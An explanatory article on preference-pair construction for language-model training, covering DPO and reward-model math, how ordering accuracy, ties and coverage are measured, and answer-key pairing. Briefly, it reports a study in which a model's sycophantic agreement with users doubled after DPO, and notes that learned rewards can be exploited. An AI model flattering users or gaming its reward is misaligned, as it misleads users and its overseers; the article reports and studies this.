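# Building preference pairs for language-model training and measuring whether they are ordered correctly

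## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs, often more than a hundred thousand, to make the models more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. The labeller is whatever determines which response is marked as better: an answer key, a vote among a model's own answers, another model, or a person.

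Here are two invented pairs.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| What is 48 + 27? | 8 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The answer is 75. | 8 + 7 = 15, write 5. 4 + 2 = 6. The answer is 65. |
| Write the first sentence of a story set in a lighthouse. | The lamp had been out for three nights before anyone on the mainland thought to row over. | It was a dark and stormy night, and the old lighthouse stood tall against the waves. |

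A short program can check the sum, and a labeller who swapped those two responses would be wrong. The lighthouse example has no correct answer to check against. Many readers would pick the sentence about the lamp, but some would not, and they would not be making the same kind of error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and a particular cultural context, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. For writing of this sort, a pair is "wrongly ordered" only if its order contradicts a judgement that one has decided to trust. That trusted judgement, whether a known answer or an expert's verdict, is the gold label.

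The mark is also relative. It gives no sign of how much better the chosen response is, or whether either response is any good.

### Where preference training comes

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. The resulting model does little except continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, points out that such a model may well respond to a quiz question with more quiz questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training usually follows. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts a task and a program tests the outcome, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running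 code against tests.

Training by imitation needs only good examples, while a preference pair also includes an example of what to avoid. People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one.

### Fitting a reward model

Labelled pairs have two main uses, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets side by side. The older one is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. The link between scores and pairs is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

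$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.73 when $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and 0.95 when it scores 3 higher.

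To fit the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, put a layer on top that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimize the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $\log$ the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

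Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored three preference datasets with one public reward model. The rejected responses in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08. In HH-RLHF, where responses are much shorter, the chosen ones averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. Because the scores share no zero point across datasets, these averages don't show that HH-RLHF's chosen responses are worse than Arena's rejected ones. The meaningful quantity is the reward gap, which is the chosen score minus the rejected score within a pair.

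Once the reward model is trained, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the language model to raise the expected score. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike the reward model's training data.

### Training the model directly with DPO

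Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from the same objective of high reward with a penalty for drifting. The best possible solution to that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\pi(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy, normally of the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

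$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)$$

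averaged over the pairs. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began is $d_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $d_l$ is the same change for the rejected response $y_l$. The whole quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, that the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 (the response is now about seven times as likely as under the reference model), and that the log-probability of the rejected response has fallen by 1. Then

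$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(0.3) = -\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$$

Now let the labeller have marked the same two responses the other way round. The "chosen" response is the one whose log-probability fell by 1:

$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times (-1 - 2) = -0.3, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(-0.3) = -\log 0.426 \approx 0.85$$

Before training, the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. *MINT* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversation, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using DPO on 1,956 pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Validation loss fell from 0.69 to 0.34, and the trained model ranked about 84% of held-out pairs as marked. That figure measures agreement with the marks, so it would look just as good if the marks shared a systematic mistake.

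### What a wrongly ordered pair does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

again averaged over the pairs. $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a quantity grows fastest as the parameters change, and $\hat r(x,y)$ is short for $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the reward that the model implicitly gives to a response. The bracket fixes the direction of the step: up for the probability of the response marked as chosen, down for the one marked as rejected. If the mark is wrong, both pushes go the wrong way. A reversed version of the sum above makes 65 more likely and 75 less likely.

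The factor in front of the bracket sets the size of the step. It is large when the model's implicit ordering is the opposite of the marked one, so once the model has learned the right order, a reversed pair produces a larger step than a correct one. In the worked example, the correctly ordered pair has a weight of $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.43, and the reversed pair has 0.57. If the model learns the right order more firmly, to a margin of 1.8, the weights become 0.14 and 0.86, and one reversed copy of the pair pushes about six times as hard as one correct copy.

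Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight, which concentrates training on pairs the model has yet to learn. But the formula cannot distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one, because the model disagrees with the label in both cases. How much damage this does in practice depends largely on the noise rate, which is the share of pairs marked in the wrong order among those where one response is better according to the gold label.

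### The added likelihood term

DPO controls only the difference between the two changes in log-probability. In the worked example they were +2 and −1. Had they been −1 and −4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.55, although the chosen response would have become less likely than it was at the start. Several methods guard against this with an extra term. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) groups them under the name "positive anchoring", and *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write useful peer-review comments, has a typical version:

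$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over pairs, with $\lambda$ a small positive number. The added part is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, applied to the chosen response. It makes the order matter in a further way, since on a reversed pair the model now also imitates the worse response outright.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

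An on-policy response is sampled from the model being trained, while an off-policy response comes from another source, such as another model, a person, or an old dataset. If developers sample responses once, from the fine-tuned model before DPO begins, those responses are on-policy at the first step and become gradually more off-policy as the model's parameters change.

*Ministral 3* (2026), the report on Mistral's models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes the fully on-policy version. For each prompt, the current model writes two responses and a separate reward model compares them. The training loss uses the reward model's probability that each response is the better one, instead of a fixed better-or-worse label. Any response that falls into an endless loop automatically loses. The Mistral team found that this method clearly beat DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and singled out the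 looping problem as a reason. This is plausible because a fixed dataset penalizes a model's faults only if they appear in it.

Off-policy pairs are easier to reuse, and they can work well. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the pairs for the reasoning version, Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, wrote the chosen responses and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the model learned something useful from the contrast between responses that it did not learn from the chosen ones alone.

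*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which a mismatch between the data and the model hurt DPO, and other work in which relying heavily on on-policy responses made training unstable.

### Preference pairs beside checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has partly replaced training on preference pairs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to this kind of reinforcement learning, because a program could check the answers to every prompt in its training set. The developers were glad to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". According to *Olmo 3*, most recent projects on reasoning models had also left out preference training.

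Olmo 3's developers put the DPO stage back, between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On ten benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, so the gap between adding only DPO and adding only reinforcement learning means little, but adding both gave the highest score. The effects of the DPO stage, including unwelcome ones, can also persist through later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model across its training stages and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

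Other developers put preference training last. The reasoning versions of Ministral 3 go through reinforcement learning first, then on-policy DPO to improve their conversation. Chang and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 106 billion parameters (12 billion active at a time), and ended with reinforcement learning against a reward model. They chose this over DPO so that the reward model would score the model's own newly generated responses. The stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. They kept it for the end because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a program that checks answers, and a short final stage gives the model less time to exploit it.

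### The four steps

Most ways of building and using preference pairs fit one pipeline:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt.
2. Order them with a labeller.
3. Select which responses to pair, and which pairs to keep.
4. Train on the pairs, with DPO or by fitting a reward model.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) used all four steps in their simplest form. It sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with a judge model, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Some recipes merge or repeat steps. Olmo 3 pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, so the order depends only on which model wrote each response. Ministral 3 samples and orders new responses throughout training, and with only two responses per prompt, there is only one possible pair. Wrong orders enter at the second step. The third step can remove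 them, or make them more common if the selection rule favours pairs the labeller got wrong, and any that remain affect the gradient.

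## How the ordering accuracy of pairs is measured

Ordering accuracy is easiest to measure where each response is simply right or wrong, as in school mathematics. A pair then has one of four gold outcomes. Suppose that a labeller orders 100 pairs and an answer key gives these counts:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Right | 20 |
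| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

In 70 of these pairs exactly one response is right, which makes them decisive. The other 30 are gold ties: the answer key gives no reason to prefer either response, though one of two correct solutions may still be clearer than the other. Write $c$ for the share of pairs in the correct order, $w$ for the share in the wrong order and $t$ for the share of gold ties. Three different figures could all go by the name "accuracy":

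$$\text{over all pairs: } c = 60\% \qquad \text{over decisive pairs: } \frac{c}{c+w} = \frac{60}{70} \approx 86\% \qquad \text{half credit for ties: } c + \frac{t}{2} = 75\%$$

Accuracy over all pairs counts every gold tie as a failure, so a labeller that must always choose could not score above 70% here, and random choice would score about 35%. On the other two measures, random choice scores 50% regardless of the number of ties. The term "ordering accuracy", used alone, means accuracy over decisive pairs. The noise rate is one minus that accuracy, which is 14% here.

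Reports of ordering accuracy should include the share of decisive pairs (one right response and one wrong), because training also uses pairs that are tied under the gold labels. In the 20 pairs with two right responses, DPO trains the model away from a correct solution, and in the 10 pairs with two wrong responses, it trains the model toward an incorrect one.

Counting over all pairs makes sense when the labeller can declare a tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied automatic scoring of machine translation. Expert ratings tied on 53% of their English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They proposed adding the number of correctly declared ties to the number of correctly ordered pairs and dividing by the total number of pairs. This measure penalises scoring methods that almost never give two translations the same score, so they also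 introduced a procedure that counts small score differences as ties.

A judge with an accuracy below 50% can still be useful. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) proves that, when judges err independently and their accuracies are known, a judge that is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because one can reverse its verdicts. Discovering that the verdicts need reversing requires gold labels.

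### The accuracy margin and Somers' D

Some papers report the accuracy margin instead, which is the share of chosen responses that are correct minus the share of rejected responses that are correct. In the example, 80 chosen responses are right (60 + 20) and 30 rejected ones are (10 + 20), so the margin is 50 points. This always equals the share of correct orders minus the share of wrong ones. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which both responses are right. Then

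$$\text{margin} = \underbrace{(c + b)}_{\text{chosen right}} - \underbrace{(w + b)}_{\text{rejected right}} = c - w$$

Pairs with two right responses cancel, and pairs with two wrong responses never enter. The margin is convenient because it needs only two averages, but it does not determine ordering accuracy unless one also knows the share of decisive pairs:

$$\text{accuracy over decisive pairs} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{margin}}{c + w}\right)$$

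For example, in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built pairs by voting among a model's own answers to competition mathematics problems. They found a margin of 57 points when the winning answer had at least half the votes. Based on that margin alone, the share of decisive pairs in the right order could be anywhere from 78.5%, if there were no gold ties, to 100%, if 43% of all pairs were gold ties.

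Somers' D, a statistic from 1962, also starts from correct orders minus wrong orders, and divides by the number of pairs that differ on one of the two variables under comparison. Here the variables are the gold label and the labeller's mark, so there are two ways to treat ties:

$$D_{\text{gold ties left out}} = \frac{60 - 10}{70} \approx 0.71 \qquad\qquad D_{\text{gold ties kept in}} = \frac{60 - 10}{100} = 0.50$$

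Both versions run from −1 to 1, and a labeller no better than chance scores 0. For a labeller that orders every pair, the version that leaves out gold ties equals twice the decisive accuracy, minus one, and the version that keeps them in equals the accuracy margin. A value of 0.80 therefore means that such a labeller ordered 90% of decisive pairs correctly if gold ties are left out, and anywhere from 90% to 100% if they are kept in. Prasad and colleagues reported values from 0.68 to 0.92 for voting but did not specify how they treated ties.

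### Comparing responses within a prompt

Ordering accuracy compares the scores of the two responses in a preference pair, which answer the same prompt. Many evaluations instead pool the responses to all prompts and test whether better responses have higher scores. These two measurements can give completely different results.

Suppose an easy question has nine right responses, each with a score of 7, and one wrong response with a score of 8. A hard question has one right response with a score of 2 and nine wrong ones, each with a score of 3. Within each question, the wrong responses score higher than the right ones, so the labeller would order all 18 decisive pairs wrongly. Pooling the responses to both questions gives ten right and ten wrong responses, and 100 ways to compare a right one with a wrong one. The right response scores higher in 81 of these comparisons, but only because scores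 are higher on the easy question.

In real data, differences between prompts can greatly increase the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and four fifths of the variation in the reference scores, was between prompts, which doesn't help order two responses to the same prompt.

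Pooled quality does matter when selecting responses from a whole dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained small reward models on groups of four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned to match each prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences within a prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version kept the 30% of all responses that it scored highest, those kept by the differences-only version had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Within-prompt accuracy is therefore the right test of how well a reward model orders pairs, but a poor guide to how well it filters a dataset.

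### Labellers that skip pairs

A labeller may also decline to order a pair, for instance because two scores are equal or a vote is split. Coverage is the share of candidate pairs that it does order. (One can also count coverage over prompts.)

Skipping hard pairs raises a labeller's measured accuracy. Suppose a set has 100 decisive pairs, 60 easy and 40 hard. Labeller A orders them all and gets 57 easy and 23 hard pairs right, for an accuracy of 80%. Labeller B orders only the easy pairs and gets 54 right, for an accuracy of 90%. B's accuracy is higher only because B skipped the hard pairs. On the easy pairs, which both ordered, A was right 95% of the time.

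The same labeller can have different accuracies depending on how many cases it is allowed to skip. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was right on 73.4% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, when it had to answer all of them. When an answer was accepted only if at least three models agreed, accuracy rose to 88.8%, but coverage fell to 71.8% of the problems. Requiring all four to agree gave 92.5% accuracy at 53.4% coverage. These figures are for answers rather than pairs, but accuracy and coverage trade off in the same way for pairs.

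A fair comparison of two labellers therefore holds coverage fixed. If one labeller has a confidence score, we can keep only its most confident verdicts, as many as the other labeller gave. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this for question answering by adjusting one method's confidence threshold until its coverage matches that of a model trained to abstain, then comparing error rates.

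One can also fix the error rate and compare coverage, the share of verdicts accepted. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use human-labelled pairs to choose how confident a judge must be before they accept its verdict. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted verdicts, the observed rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. Their method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. The error limit is guaranteed only if the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

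Giving half credit for each skipped pair is a cruder remedy, equivalent to deciding those pairs by coin flip. It gives labeller A 80% and labeller B 74%. Landesberg reports that when GPT-5 scored responses one at a time, about two thirds of within-prompt comparisons were ties, since the judge used only about 20 distinct values. Its agreement with the reference order was 67.6% with ties dropped and 55.2% with half credit. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. Agreement rose from 75.2% to 81.1% with ties dropped, but from 60.5% to 80.6% with half credit, because most of the improvement came from pairs the judge had previously tied.

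How ties are scored can change the direction of a result. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, took four votes per item from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, showing the two candidates in each order equally often. Making the judge's output less random raised the share of two-against-two votes from 19% to 39%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when these split votes counted as failures to answer, but rose by 8.0 points when a coin flip decided them. With only 40 items, neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.84-point difference between them is.

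Which rule is appropriate depends on the cost of skipping. Feng and colleagues express this as

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{wrong}) + k \cdot P(\text{skipped})$$

where $k$ is the cost of a skipped item relative to a wrong one. Half credit corresponds to $k = 0.5$. Someone who builds training pairs and has plenty of prompts can discard a doubtful pair cheaply, so a low $k$ is reasonable. Someone with a few hundred prompts in a specialized field may need a higher one.

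A judge sometimes skips a pair by accident, by giving a verdict that can't be read. Li records these verdicts as missing and calculates the judge's accuracy from the rest, which is harmless if few are missing. But when Feng and colleagues ran Claude Haiku on items from JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, 82% of its outputs were invalid. An accuracy based on the remaining 18% would be weak evidence of the judge's performance on the whole set.

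### How many pairs a measurement needs

If $n$ decisive pairs are independent and the accuracy is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

for 400 pairs at 80%. That is 2 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Only decisive pairs count towards $n$, so in the example with 60, 10, 20 and 10 pairs, the 86% rests on 70 pairs and has a standard error of about 4 points. Among public test sets, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in Li's version and the older RewardBench has 2,985. At 80% accuracy, their standard errors would be 2.1 and 0.7 points.

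Pairs that share a prompt are not independent. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) forms every possible pair from the $N$ responses to a prompt, which gives $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and one badly scored response can put seven of them in the wrong order, so the formula would underestimate the error. The usual remedy, which Landesberg follows, is to resample whole prompts many times, recalculate the accuracy each time and see how much it varies.

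### Accuracy depends on which pairs are tested

A labeller's ordering accuracy depends on which pairs it is measured on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy with respect to a particular distribution of response pairs.

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. For two random responses to a prompt, the difference in quality and the difference in error then have the same distribution. The scores put the pair in the wrong order when the error difference has the opposite sign from the quality difference and is larger in magnitude. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so both hold for a quarter of random pairs, and the scores order the remaining 75% correctly.

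Now consider only pairs with a score gap of $g$. On average, half the gap reflects a real difference in quality, and the other half is error. More exactly, the quality difference is normal with mean $g/2$ and variance 1, so

$$P(\text{correct order} \mid \text{gap } g) = \Phi(g/2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Score gap | Pairs in the correct order |
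|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

The labeller is the same in every row. Only about one random pair in twenty has a gap of 4 or more, so a test on random pairs is a poor guide to how accurately a training set of such pairs is ordered. The formula also holds when developers sample several responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest, if they choose by score alone. With four responses per prompt, this rule would put roughly 90% of pairs in the right order.

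The random-pair calculation extends to errors of any size. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma$ and error has standard deviation $\delta$, the noise rate on random pairs is $\arctan(\delta/\sigma)/\pi$. An experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, provides a check on this formula. They added normal errors to a large reward model's scores for summaries of Reddit posts, and raised the standard deviation of the errors until the noise rate reached a target. They needed a standard deviation of 0.70 for a noise rate of 10%, 1.55 for 20%, 2.15 for 25% and 2.90 for 30%. If $\sigma$ is set to 2.15 to match the 25% figure, the formula gives 0.70, 1.56 and 2.96 for the other three. This supports the assumption that quality differences are roughly normal. It cannot support the assumption that errors are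 normal, because the experimenters chose normal errors.

With real scoring errors, accuracy could stop rising with the gap or even fall. This could happen if a reward model occasionally gives a bad response an enormous score, because the pairs with the widest gaps would then include many of those mistakes.

Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two responses' gold labels are. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 compared two responses directly and was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small difference in reference score and 94.1% of pairs with a large one. Developers can't select training pairs by true quality because they don't know it. The builders of a test set can, and a test set full of obvious pairs overstates every labeller's accuracy.

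Test and training pairs can also differ in their prompts and in the source of their responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the model being trained writes responses unlike those in the benchmark. The safest procedure is to build the training pairs, apply every selection rule, and then draw a random sample of the finished pairs for gold labelling.

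### Gold labels for open-ended tasks

For a task like the lighthouse story, the gold label is usually expert judgment, the majority vote of several annotators, or the score of a stronger reward model. The same labeller's accuracy can differ depending on which of these is used.

Controlled experiments often use a reward model to supply the gold labels. Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences, then used it both to define the correct order of each pair and to judge the trained language model, which had 770 million parameters. Because the reward model defined the correct order, they could set the noise rate precisely. A noise rate of 20% in their experiment means that 20% of the labels contradict the reward model, but it doesn't measure how many would contradict a person.

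With human gold labels, the annotators' own mistakes limit the accuracy that one can measure. Suppose that every pair has a truly better response, and that annotators find it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

If an annotator is right 80% of the time, a perfect labeller would agree with them only 80% of the time. A labeller that is right 90% of the time would agree with them $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time, since the two also agree when both are wrong. A majority vote of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, so using it as the gold label would raise a perfect labeller's agreement to 89.6%.

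One can estimate a labeller's accuracy from how often labellers agree. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, does this for judgements with three possible verdicts. Two human annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that a typical annotator is right 83.9% of the time if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong verdicts. The model under test agreed with humans 60.3% of the time, and correcting for the humans' errors raises its estimated accuracy to 68.9%.

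The accuracy of such corrections depends on their assumptions. Annotators who share a bias, for example towards longer responses, often agree without being right, which makes them look more reliable than they are. A model with the same bias can then exceed the supposed limit. Low agreement is ambiguous as well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that when most comparisons are close calls, the labels of careful and careless annotators look statistically alike, and telling them apart takes many expert-checked examples.

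Some pairs may also have no single correct order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining annotators' answers removes noise. People may instead disagree because they have different values, or answer without having had any preference beforehand. When values differ, the majority label describes only the majority's preference, and annotators in the minority have not made an error. For such pairs, the distribution of votes is more informative than an accuracy figure.

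### Agreement with another model

Since human labels are expensive, developers often check one model's ordering of pairs against another's. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), for instance, used GPT-4 to judge 1,000 pairs from subsets of a dataset that a reward model had labelled, and took higher agreement between the two models as a sign of less label noise.

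Agreement between two models is reasonable evidence that a pair is ordered correctly if the models make different mistakes. For example, two models that each order 80% of decisive pairs correctly will agree on 68% of those pairs if their errors are independent, 100% if they make exactly the same errors, and 60% if they never err on the same pair.

Models often make the same errors on hard questions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, when four models from different families agreed unanimously, they were right on 99.5% of problems in the mathematics set MATH-500 but only 76.9% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Checking against gold labels, even on a few hundred pairs, shows whether agreement can stand in for accuracy on a given task.

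### Reward accuracy in DPO logs

Training software for DPO often logs a number called "reward accuracy". It is the share of pairs for which the DPO margin is positive:

$$\beta\,(d_w - d_l) > 0$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are, as before, the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Like the 84% reported in *MINT*, it measures agreement with the marks, right or wrong.

If 20% of the training pairs are in the wrong order and the model memorizes every pair, its reward accuracy on those pairs reaches 100%, while their ordering accuracy remains 80%. On held-out pairs with the same noise rate, a model that ranked every pair in its true order would have a reward accuracy of 80%, because it would rank the wrongly ordered pairs the opposite way.

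Suppose a model reproduces the marks on 84 of 100 held-out decisive pairs, and 20 of the 100 marks are wrong. If the 16 marks it contradicts are all wrong, it orders 96 pairs correctly. If they are all correct, it orders 64 correctly. Either way, it reproduces at least four wrong marks, which suggests that the labeller's errors follow a pattern a model can learn.

A pair can have a positive margin even when the model is more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one with −50, and training moves them to −58 and −51. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.3, so the pair is logged as correct, but the model still gives the rejected response about 1,100 times the probability of the chosen one.

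## Pairs ordered by a known answer or by how the responses were made

A developer can often order a pair without scoring either response. If the problem has a known answer, a response that reaches it ranks above one that doesn't. Otherwise, the developer can make one response worse on purpose or take the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model.

### Answer keys

The standard rule comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They applied it to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using about 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

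1. Sample 30 solutions to each problem from the current model.
2. Compare each final answer with the key, and split the solutions into a correct and an incorrect group.
3. Go through the two groups in parallel, pairing a correct solution (chosen) with an incorrect one (rejected), until there are 10 pairs. If a group runs out, start again from its first member.
4. Skip the problem if either group is empty.
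5. Train on the pairs, using DPO with the added likelihood term, and repeat from step 1 with the trained model.

For example, with 27 correct and 3 incorrect solutions, ten correct solutions appear once each, and each incorrect one appears three or four times. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and test accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds.

This rule doesn't distinguish between correct solutions. *HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does, using a process reward model to score every step and rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. It then ranks the correct and incorrect solutions separately and pairs the top $k$ of each, where $k$ is the size of the smaller group. From six correct and two incorrect solutions, it would keep the two best-rated correct ones and both incorrect ones. The scores affect only which solutions enter the pairs, since the answer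 key still determines the order.

### Prompts that give no pair

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, $n$ samples fail to give a pair with probability

$$P(\text{no pair}) = (1-p)^n + p^n$$

where the first term covers the case in which every sample is wrong and the second the case in which every sample is right.

| Success rate per sample | No pair from 8 samples | No pair from 30 samples |
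|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 74% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 21% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

In practice, many problems can yield no pair. As a comparison for their voting method, Prasad and colleagues built answer-key pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They took eight samples per problem, plus eight more random ones to find rejected responses. In the first round they obtained pairs for 4,400 of 6,700 GSM8K problems (66%) and 2,700 of 6,700 problems (40%) from MATH, a set of competition problems. The untrained model solved 14.5% of MATH test problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, eight samples would have included no correct answer for only about 29% of them. Instead, 60% yielded no pair, which suggests that the model's successes were concentrated on a minority of problems.

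As a model improves, easy prompts start to drop out instead, because it no longer gives wrong answers to pair with the correct ones. Pang and colleagues also trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where their pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. The model had stopped giving wrong answers to many questions, even though they made its sampling more random in the third round. On GSM8K, they kept the hardest problems by adding the human-written solution to each group of correct responses, which is possible only if such solutions exist.

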